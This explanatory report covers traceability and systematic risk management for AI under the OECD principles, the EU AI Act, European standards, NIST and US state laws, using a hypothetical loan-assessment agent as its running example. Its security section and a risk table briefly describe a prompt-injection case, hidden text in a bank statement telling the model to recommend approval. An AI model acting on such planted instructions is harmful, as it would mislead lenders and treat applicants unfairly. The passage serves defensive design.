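# Traceability and systematic risk management for robust and secure AI systems

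## Where the duties come from and whom they bind

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records kept at the time, how an AI system was built and how it functioned on a given occasion. Systematic risk management is the continuing work of identifying how a system could harm people, estimating how likely and how severe each harm is, and reducing the risks that are too large. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has recommended both for AI since 2019. The European Union has since written binding versions into law, though the main ones do not apply yet.

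A hypothetical lender receives 50,000 loan applications a year and passes each one to a credit-assessment agent, software that uses a large language model to read documents, query other systems and reach a recommendation. The agent takes 12 steps per application, and the lender records them all. Five are calls to the language model, and the other seven fetch documents or call tools such as a credit-bureau search. The ordered sequence of steps that leads to one decision is called a trajectory. A loan officer reads the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision.

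One self-employed applicant disputes her refusal because she believes the lender has her income wrong. With a record of the trajectory, the lender's complaints staff can check which tax return the agent retrieved, what figure the model took from it and what the loan officer had on screen. If she is right, the lender can correct the figure and decide again. If she was refused on another ground, the staff can see that too. Without the record, they could only run the agent again, and the result might differ because a language model may give a different answer each time and the software may have changed since.

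Risk management matters more for the other applicants. Someone doing it properly would have asked before launch how the agent might misread self-employed people's papers, how often this would happen, how much it would harm them, and which check would catch the mistake. After the complaint, they would look for the same error in other applications. At this lender, an error in one application in a thousand affects 50 people a year, and few of them may ever complain.

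### The OECD Recommendation and its 2024 revision

The OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, which the OECD expects them to do their best to honour. The Council also calls on "AI actors", meaning everyone who takes an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, to apply the principles according to their roles.

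In 2019, traceability and systematic risk management were part of Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. When ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, they expanded on both ideas and moved them to Principle 1.5, on accountability. Under the current 1.5(b), AI actors should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". Under 1.5(c), they should continually apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle".

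The move changed the setting of the two duties more than their substance. Records seemed to be a means of building a system that works when they came under robustness, but under accountability they are also evidence an organisation uses to answer for its system, even when nothing has failed. The ministers also widened the range of people involved by adding responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. For the lender, this includes the company that provides the language model.

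The revision left the Recommendation non-binding. The OECD's web guide to the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep a system robust, safe and secure. This may be left over from the 2019 layout, but both practices support robustness wherever the text places them. The guide also distinguishes traceability from explainability. Traceability concerns records of where data came from and how people cleaned them, though not necessarily the data themselves. A trace can therefore show the complaints staff which tax return the agent read without explaining why the model gave it a particular weight.

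"Each phase" refers to the phases of the AI lifecycle as the OECD describes it: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building a model or adapting an existing one; testing, evaluation, verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; and retirement. Teams often repeat phases or take them out of order, and they may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. The disputed refusal happened during operation, but its cause could lie much earlier, for instance in a test set with hardly any self-employed people, so records that begin on launch day may not be enough.

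### Robustness, security and safety

People often use these three words interchangeably. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably despite errors, unusual inputs and changed conditions. For example, when an applicant photographs a payslip at an angle, a robust agent still reads the salary correctly or flags that it cannot.

Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to alter a system's behaviour, extract its contents or disable it. For example, if an applicant hides white text in a bank statement instructing the model to recommend approval, a secure agent does not act on it. Security needs separate tests from robustness, because testing the agent on more photographs of payslips will not reveal a weakness to hidden instructions.

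Safety is protection from harm. The agent could read every payslip correctly, withstand every attack and still be unsafe if it marked down applicants with a gap in their earnings and so refused loans to women who had taken maternity leave and would have repaid. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, counts interference with fundamental rights, including economic interference, as harm, so safety is at issue even where nobody is physically hurt.

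The OECD separates the three properties less sharply. It counts digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system should withstand, and it stresses that the properties are interlinked. For example, an intruder who corrupts the lender's credit-bureau data exploits a security weakness and harms honest applicants.

### From principle to binding duty

A principle becomes a duty when a legislature writes it into law, names who must comply and gives an authority the power to enforce it. The EU did this with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's definition of an AI system, which CEN reproduces in its draft, matches the OECD's revised definition of November 2023 almost word for word.

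The OECD addresses its principles to everyone who builds or runs AI, but the EU AI Act applies its strictest product requirements only to high-risk systems. These are either systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, or AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The loan agent falls under Annex III, even though a loan officer makes the final decision. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people.

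The duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. If a software company developed the loan agent and sells it under its own brand, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name, the lender would be both. A deployer can also become a provider later, for example by putting its own trademark on a system it bought.

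Most of the weight falls on the provider:

- Under Article 9, it must run a risk management system throughout the lifecycle.
- Under Article 12, it must build the system so that it can record events automatically.
- Under Article 15, it must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The deployer must use the system as instructed, monitor it and keep the logs under its control.

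Article 12 is narrower than the OECD's concept of traceability. CEN's drafters interpret it as the ability to reconstruct enough from automatic logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That definition does not include the refused applicant, and a log could meet it while omitting the income figure she disputes. Her right to an explanation rests on other provisions, and the draft may still change, but a lender that wants to be able to answer her should plan to record more than this minimum.

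### When the duties apply

None of the three articles applies to the loan agent yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and signed on 8 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The legislators postponed the date because standards, common specifications and guidance were missing, and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. They concluded that keeping the old date could raise compliance costs significantly and without justification. They also wrote that they wanted to ease implementation without reducing the level of protection. That aim is hard to reconcile with the position of someone refused a loan in early 2027, when the agent that assessed her need not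 meet Article 12, although data-protection and consumer-credit law still apply to the lender. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported the banks' relief and included a reminder that the duty to tell customers about chatbots would still start in August.

A high-risk system already on the market before its new date is also exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. The European Union legislators explain in the recitals that once the first unit is lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of the loan agent in November 2027, it may go on selling the same type and model to other lenders with no new duties. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change that ends the exemption as a substantial modification,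 and adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could be short-lived for an agent built on a language model, since providers replace such models often. The provider would have to assess case by case whether a replacement changes the design significantly.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 deliberately uses words like "appropriate" without specifying what an engineer should build. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman (the EU's watchdog for maladministration), EU legislators have confined many product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and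 CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national members and other stakeholders comment on each one in an enquiry. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

That last act creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the public authority then bears the burden of disproving conformity. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that takes another route must demonstrate conformity itself. The Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". The presumption applies to the system, so the lender could not cite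 it to prove that a particular refusal was correct.

The standards are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By the October update, one harmonised standard was out and the rest were still in development. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the individual projects and marks drafts with the prefix "pr".

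| Standard | Subject | Related article | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Published July 2026; in effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development; sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international standard) | 12, through prEN 18229-1 | In development in July 2026; prEN 18229-1 cites it as a final draft |

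EN 18286 covers the quality management system that a provider must have under Article 17, which is how the company organises its work. It took effect after a Commission decision that Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that "This standard changes everything", but it changes less for the loan agent. Even if the software company followed the standard fully, this would not create a presumption that the agent's logs are adequate or its defences sound.

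The standards more closely related to the disputed refusal are unfinished. *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* would require providers who follow it to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to its abstract. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for the general-purpose language model inside the agent, European Parliament Research notes. It points instead to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

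Time is tight even after the delay. The catalogue entry for CEN's logging draft gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption on 12 July to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would provide a presumption of conformity from about the start of September 2027, three months before Article 12 applies to the loan agent. The software company cannot realistically wait that long to design its logs, so it will have to work from drafts and accept that details may change.

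In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the final formal vote on any standard whose enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* presents this as exceptional and temporary, with the enquiry still open to all national members and stakeholders. But when they skip the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a sound objection to the logging draft could come too late for the text that first gains legal effect. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to see that the standards bodies work more openly.

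### Duties outside the EU

Some comparable duties are already in force elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, must run a risk management plan and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. In the United States, Regulation B, an older federal rule that doesn't mention AI, imposes some of the same duties. A lender that rejects a consumer's application must be able to give the specific reasons and must keep the application records for 25 months. Several US states have also added their own AI laws.

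## Choosing a risk management framework

A risk management framework sets out the procedures that an organisation follows to manage its risks. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies have all published frameworks for AI. The EU AI Act lets the software company behind the loan agent choose how to manage the agent's risks. The lender and the supplier of the language model also have choices to make, under different duties.

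Nearly all the frameworks involve identifying, assessing and treating risks, then checking the results. They differ more in whose losses count as risks.

### Risk to an organisation and harm to a person

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a general guide to managing risks of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the guide. Managers first establish the context and the criteria for judging risks. They then identify, analyse and evaluate the risks and choose treatments, while keeping records and consulting the people concerned. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies this process to AI and adds lists of AI-related objectives and sources of risk. Both documents contain guidance rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against them.

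Under the AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. Suppose the loan agent handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, and the lender would have earned €400 on each of those loans. The 50 wrong refusals cost the lender €20,000 a year. A manager following ISO 31000 could reasonably accept that loss if an extra check cost more than 40 cents per application, because checking all 50,000 would then cost more than it saved. Under the Act's definition, however, the risk is the harm to the 50 people who were refused loans they qualified for, perhaps for a van they need for work, and the lender's loss is not counted.

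If a lender makes fair treatment one of its objectives, ISO 31000 covers loan applicants too, but their protection still depends on how much weight management gives that objective. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas standards for the Act must prioritise risks to individuals. The centre also wanted the new standards to cover a product from conception to use, as safety standards for other products do.

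### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI work. The organisation must decide which activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assess and treat risks, train its staff, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also compare its controls with a reference list and justify leaving out any control on that list. A certification body can then check whether the organisation meets the requirements and issue a certificate. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry for the European edition, describes the aim as helping an organisation to develop or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives".

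The standard requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, including applicants, and society. But the organisation decides for itself which consequences it will accept.

A certificate would mean that an auditor has examined how the software company governs AI, perhaps by sampling a few projects that may not have included the loan agent. A lender could not learn from it how often the agent misreads tax returns, whether the agent's logs would satisfy Article 12, or whether hidden text in a bank statement can influence its output. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the particular system meets the legal requirements.

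Even as evidence about the organisation, the certificate does not meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires, which is why the Commission requested a separate standard. The "EN" prefix on the European edition may mislead buyers, because it means only that CEN has adopted the text as a European standard, which does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. The certificate still has some value, because a company that has earned it already controls its documents and has assigned responsibilities.

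### What EN 18286 makes a provider do

EN 18286 is the standard that the Commission ordered. In its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. This definition is unusual compared with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which centres on satisfying customers. An agent could satisfy the lender without meeting the AI Act requirements.

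Under the draft, the software company would first identify the rules that apply and write a strategy for complying with them. Its management would set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. During development, the company would control the design, verify and validate the system, manage data, write the product documentation and plan how to address risks. After release, it would have procedures for suppliers, changes, monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. An optional annex describes how to consult people about fundamental rights. For the loan agent, this could mean asking self-employed borrowers which of their documents lenders usually misunderstand.

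The hazards of individual AI systems fall under prEN 18228 (*AI Risk Management*), an unfinished CEN standard, rather than EN 18286. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement from the British national standards body, therefore overstates what EN 18286 offers when it advertises a presumption of conformity with the Act. Buyers can check how far the presumption extends in the annex that matches each of the standard's clauses to the law.

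### The NIST framework and its revision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a position between the two camps. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and it counts harm to individuals, groups and society as well as to the organisation itself. NIST arranges the work into four functions:

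- **Govern** covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, such as who may switch the loan agent off.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for and whom it could affect. Here the lender would notice that self-employed applicants send in different papers from employees.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking, for instance how often the agent gets self-employed people's income wrong.
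- **Manage** covers deciding what to do, such as having a person check those applicants' income by hand.

Under NIST's framework, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so two lenders could both follow it carefully and still tolerate very different error rates.

Profiles adapt the framework to particular uses. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024, which suits an agent built on a language model. One of the risks it covers is confabulation, where a model confidently produces something false, such as an income figure that appears in none of the applicant's documents. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined a further profile for critical infrastructure in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, but only as a concept note.

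For security, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* builds on the agency's separate Cybersecurity Framework. It covers protecting AI systems, defending against attacks that use AI, and using AI in defence. The profile is still a draft, and NIST is reviewing comments on it. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence" following an executive order of October 2026.

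NIST is also revising the main framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised version has appeared, so version 1.0 remains the one to use. It lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the revision could change how NIST treats fairness. A lender would be unwise to let its checks for discrimination depend on the revision, because anti-discrimination law applies to lenders regardless.

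American national banks also have to consider the framework that their federal supervisor, the OCC (2026), has given its examiners, which covers AI in credit decisions. Examiners assess what AI adds to the credit, compliance and operational risks a bank already manages, rather than treating it as a separate category of risk. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework mostly covers risks to the organisation, although it includes harm to applicants through compliance with lending law.

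### Frameworks for the most capable models

The company that trains the language model has other dangers to consider, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies first wrote their own frameworks for these dangers, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Typically, a company names the capabilities it worries about, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a threshold. Legislators then adopted the idea and required large developers to write such a framework.

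| Framework | Who is bound | What they must write down | What triggers action | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it, if their general-purpose model poses systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | A safety and security framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | The model's risk reaches a tier that the developer has defined as unacceptable | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
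| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A public framework for catastrophic risk, and a public report with each new frontier model | Thresholds the developer sets; a critical safety incident triggers a report to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, defined much as in California | A similar public framework | The developer's thresholds; a safety incident triggers a report to the state | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
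| Companies' own frameworks | The company that adopts one | Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards | Tests indicating that a model has reached a threshold | Voluntary in themselves, but SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the framework they publish |

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own risk management framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. However, the developer still chooses the thresholds, and it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law therefore works better against companies that break their commitments than against those that make few. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

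All four frameworks focus on very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fifty wrongly refused loans would fall far below SB 53's threshold and outside the EU chapter's four risks. The model's supplier could comply fully with these frameworks without testing whether the model can read a tax return.

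### How the OECD divides responsibility

When three companies are involved in one refusal, someone has to decide which should act. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, addresses this problem. Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with the harms connected with a business, including those that arise through its suppliers and customers. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law.

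The OECD groups companies by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs, such as data, code, models, computing power and finance. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them in its own business. The lender belongs in Group 3 and the software company in Group 2. The model's supplier fits both Group 1, because its model is an input to the agent, and Group 2, because it built and tested that model. The OECD allows for such overlaps. It also notes that in its principles, "deploy" means to make a system available for use, so a "deployer" in the EU's sense is a Group 3 user.

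How much a company must do about a particular harm depends on its connection to that harm, not on which group it belongs to. The OECD distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. If the lender ignored a written warning about self-employed applicants and refused the woman based on a misread income, it caused her harm and should put it right. If the software company sold the agent without testing it on such applicants' papers, it probably contributed, and should fix the agent and help remedy the harm. The model's supplier may only be linked to the harm, in which case it would be expected to use its influence over the other two companies. But if the supplier had hidden a known fault in how the model reads tables of figures, it would also have contributed.

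The guidance sets out six measures, which companies should carry out continually and often at the same time. Companies build responsible conduct into their policies and management, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what they have done, and provide or support a remedy where appropriate. The OECD believes other frameworks cover remedies and consultation with affected people less fully. ISO 31000 does include consultation, but it gives the refused applicant no way to obtain redress. Under the OECD's system, anyone can complain about a multinational company to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that offers mediation. The office can make recommendations, but its procedures depend on the parties' consent.

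OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the OECD's guidance for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. OECD Watch, a civil society network, had lobbied for stronger wording but still considers the guidance useful. The OECD deliberately left the choice of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is a fair reason, but a small software company that does not already know what to look for must then identify most of the risks itself.

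### Paperwork and crosswalks

A company that followed all these documents could end up writing the same risk assessment several times under different headings. This is the usual complaint about AI frameworks, and lawmakers have some sympathy with it. In a recital to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, they acknowledge that compliance has been more burdensome than expected. The law also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. But they attribute the extra burden to the same delays that led to the postponement. Companies were struggling partly because the document they needed did not exist, so the recital is weak evidence that there are too many frameworks.

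The usual way to handle overlapping frameworks is a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another so that a company can reuse its work. NIST publishes crosswalks for its framework, and the draft of EN 18286 has annexes matching it to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC also lets a provider build the new requirements into its existing quality system. The OECD opens each step of its guidance with a list of related provisions in other frameworks. According to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance was due in mid-2026.

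The evidence that crosswalks save work is thin. The OECD expects a company that properly follows other frameworks to meet many of the OECD's recommendations too. This is plausible, but it is the publisher's judgement rather than a measurement of hours saved. A crosswalk can also match clauses that cover the same subject but require different things. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 include risk assessment, but an assessment that records only the lender's €20,000 loss will not satisfy a rule about harm to applicants. Test results, supplier contracts and training records are much easier to reuse across frameworks. A sensible company would keep one file for the loan agent, assess harm to people first, and add an index for each framework that a customer or authority asks about.

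### The choice for the loan agent

As the provider, the software company has the least freedom in choosing a framework. EN 18286 is the obvious choice for organising its work because it already gives a presumption of conformity. For the agent itself, the company should work from the draft of prEN 18228, and it could use NIST's generative AI profile as a checklist of possible problems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth the expense if customers demand one, but it should be a lower priority.

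The lender needs to consider both risks to itself and harm to applicants. Its existing risk management, probably along the lines of ISO 31000, can handle bad loans and the risk of the software company going out of business. The NIST framework is a better fit for harm to applicants because it is open to organisations that only use AI and would also cover the lender's other systems. The lender should add the OECD's step on remedies. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 27 of the AI Act will also require the lender to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

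If the lender were also the provider, it would have the software company's duties as well. Where EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, following those rules counts under Article 17 as having most of the required quality management system. The lender would still have to add risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

The model's supplier would follow the EU Code of Practice and the state laws if its model and revenue are large enough, but those rules don't cover lending. The software company needs information from the supplier about the model's abilities and limits, which the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give to companies that build on them. The Act also requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will exchange.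 They should settle most of the division below in that contract.

| Risk | Main owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a self-employed applicant's income | Software company | Sample papers and reports of errors from the lender |
| Hidden text in a document sways the recommendation | Software company | The supplier's information on the model's known weaknesses |
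| A new version of the model changes the agent's behaviour | Software company | Advance notice from the supplier, and time to test |
| The loan officer approves recommendations without reading the file | Lender | Clear instructions and a usable screen from the software company |
| An applicant gets no correction after a wrong refusal | Lender | Records of the trajectory, in a form its complaints staff can read |
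| The model helps someone to plan a large-scale attack | Model's supplier | Reports of suspicious use from companies that build on the model |

When one company is the main owner of a risk, the other two still have their own duties. Even if the contract makes the software company responsible for misread incomes, the lender must still monitor the agent, and the lender's loan officer still signs the refusal.

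## Identifying, estimating and controlling risks

Once the software company knows which risks it is responsible for, Article 9 of the AI Act requires it, as the provider, to work out and document how each one could harm an applicant, how often that would happen and what to do about it. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the lender charges more interest than self-employed people can afford, the software company does not have to solve that.

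CEN's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, turns the article into a procedure. It builds on product-safety practice and takes some definitions from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 March 2027. An earlier summary of its scope had mentioned effects on organisations, the market and society. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May draft covers only risks to people's health, safety and rights, including those that arise through damage to property or the environment.

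### From intended purpose to harm

The analysis starts with the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for the system, including its context and conditions. Sales material counts as evidence of that purpose, as do the instructions and technical documentation. Suppose the software company's instructions describe an agent that prepares recommendations for a loan officer to review, but its brochure advertises decisions made without staff. The company would have to assess the risks of running the agent without an officer's review, or change the brochure.

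The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be deliberate. For example, an officer who approves forty of the agent's recommendations in ten minutes is misusing it, and any provider could foresee this.

Article 9 handles misuse clumsily. Providers must estimate the risks of misuse, but the step on adopting measures refers back only to risks that arise when people use the system as intended. A provider could try to argue that it therefore need not act on misuse, but the argument is weak because a later paragraph calls for design measures against all the risks in the provider's analysis. The recital on risk management, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says providers should mitigate risks in light of both the intended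 purpose and foreseeable misuse.

CEN's drafters then separate four things that people often lump together as "the risk". In the loan agent's case, one chain could look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The credit-bureau search can return another person's record |
| Risk scenario | The events that lead from the hazard to someone's exposure | Two people share a name, the search picks the wrong one, and the model overlooks the different address |
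| Hazardous situation | The circumstances in which someone is exposed | The officer has a recommendation to refuse, based on a stranger's debts |
| Harm | Injury to health or interference with rights | The applicant is refused a loan she qualified for |

Keeping the four apart shows where a control could break the chain and reveals harms that a quick list would miss. For example, the stranger whose debts appear on the officer's screen has lost some privacy, even if the officer spots the mistake and the applicant gets her loan.

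### Finding the hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the parts upwards. An analyst lists each component, asks how it could fail, and notes the causes, effects, warning signs and controls. For the loan agent, the obvious components to list are its 12 recorded steps. Many analysts also rate each failure for how often it occurs, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings into a risk priority number, a practice that *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes as semi-quantitative. The number is useful for sorting a long list, but it can mislead. On scales of 1 to 10, a rare failure that ruins someone (2 × 10 × 2) gets the same 40 points as a frequent nuisance (10 × 2 × 2).

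In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an event to prevent, such as refusing a qualified applicant because of someone else's debts, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. In this example, the search must return the wrong record, and both the model and the officer must fail to detect the error. Because the tree shows which failures must coincide, it is a good starting point for calculating the event's probability.

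System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is concerned with who controls what. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out its four steps, which would go roughly as follows for the loan agent:

1. The analysts list the losses that matter to each group of people and the conditions that could lead to them. They turn each condition into a constraint, for example that an officer must never decide on another person's record.
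2. They draw the control structure. The model steers the officer through its recommendation, and the officer's corrections should flow back to the software company.
3. They take each control action and ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, or too long or short.
4. They look for reasons why that might happen. An officer might approve too early because the screen shows the recommendation before the documents.

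STPA can identify hazards that arise even when no component has failed. The credit bureau returns the best match for the name it received, the model summarises that record accurately, and the officer follows procedure by relying on the summary, but the record may belong to the wrong person. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives this kind of interaction as the reason for using STPA on a medical robot, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the same reason for using it on AI systems that operate exactly as trained.

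| Method | Finds readily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Failures of single parts, such as a search that times out or a misread figure | Harm that arises while every part works |
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that lead to one known harm | Harms that nobody chose to analyse, such as the stranger's loss of privacy, and causes that several failures share |
| STPA | Unsafe interactions between people, software and organisations | How often anything happens, and faults in parts that the analysts left out of the model |

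*From Silos to Systems* (2024) compares FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models in creative work. STPA gave the analysis more structure and covered hazards from the models' surroundings, such as how a company organises development. This difference is partly due to how analysts usually apply FMEA, which can also include human and organisational failures. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes unclear escalation paths and automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer suggests, in an FMEA designed for AI.

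Analysts filling in the rows will still miss some failure modes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes asking language models how an automated radiotherapy-planning workflow could fail. Of the 190 failure modes they suggested, 44 were discarded as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. Earlier analyses of the same workflow had not identified the remaining 79, which included 40 software errors and 19 operator errors. The 79 had an average risk priority number of only 36, so the earlier analyses had probably missed few serious risks, but they were far from complete.

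The closest published parallel to the loan officer is a clinician who reads an AI system's diagnosis and makes the final decision. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to that relationship in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. They began with four losses, including harm to the patient and delayed or incorrect treatment, and five hazards. The hazards included the clinician relying too heavily on the system, and the clinician distrusting it and ignoring good advice. They derived guidelines for the screen and its explanations from the unsafe actions they found.

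Some of the constraints that Hagiwara and colleagues propose only restate the hazard as a prohibition. For example, they tell a clinician not to rely too heavily on the system, but until someone defines "too heavily", a designer has little to build from and a tester can't measure compliance. They also left data quality and algorithmic failures out of the analysis. That was reasonable for a study of human interaction, but a lender that used the same scope would never examine why the search returned the wrong record.

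STPA can also produce more hazards than a team can handle. Hong and colleagues applied it to an ordinary chatbot that recommends walking trails, using GPT-4o for much of the listing. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o analysed all the losses within minutes for less than $2. They designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. Their position paper has one worked example, which shows that listing hazards has become cheap but not that the list is right, and somebody still has to decide which hazards deserve attention.

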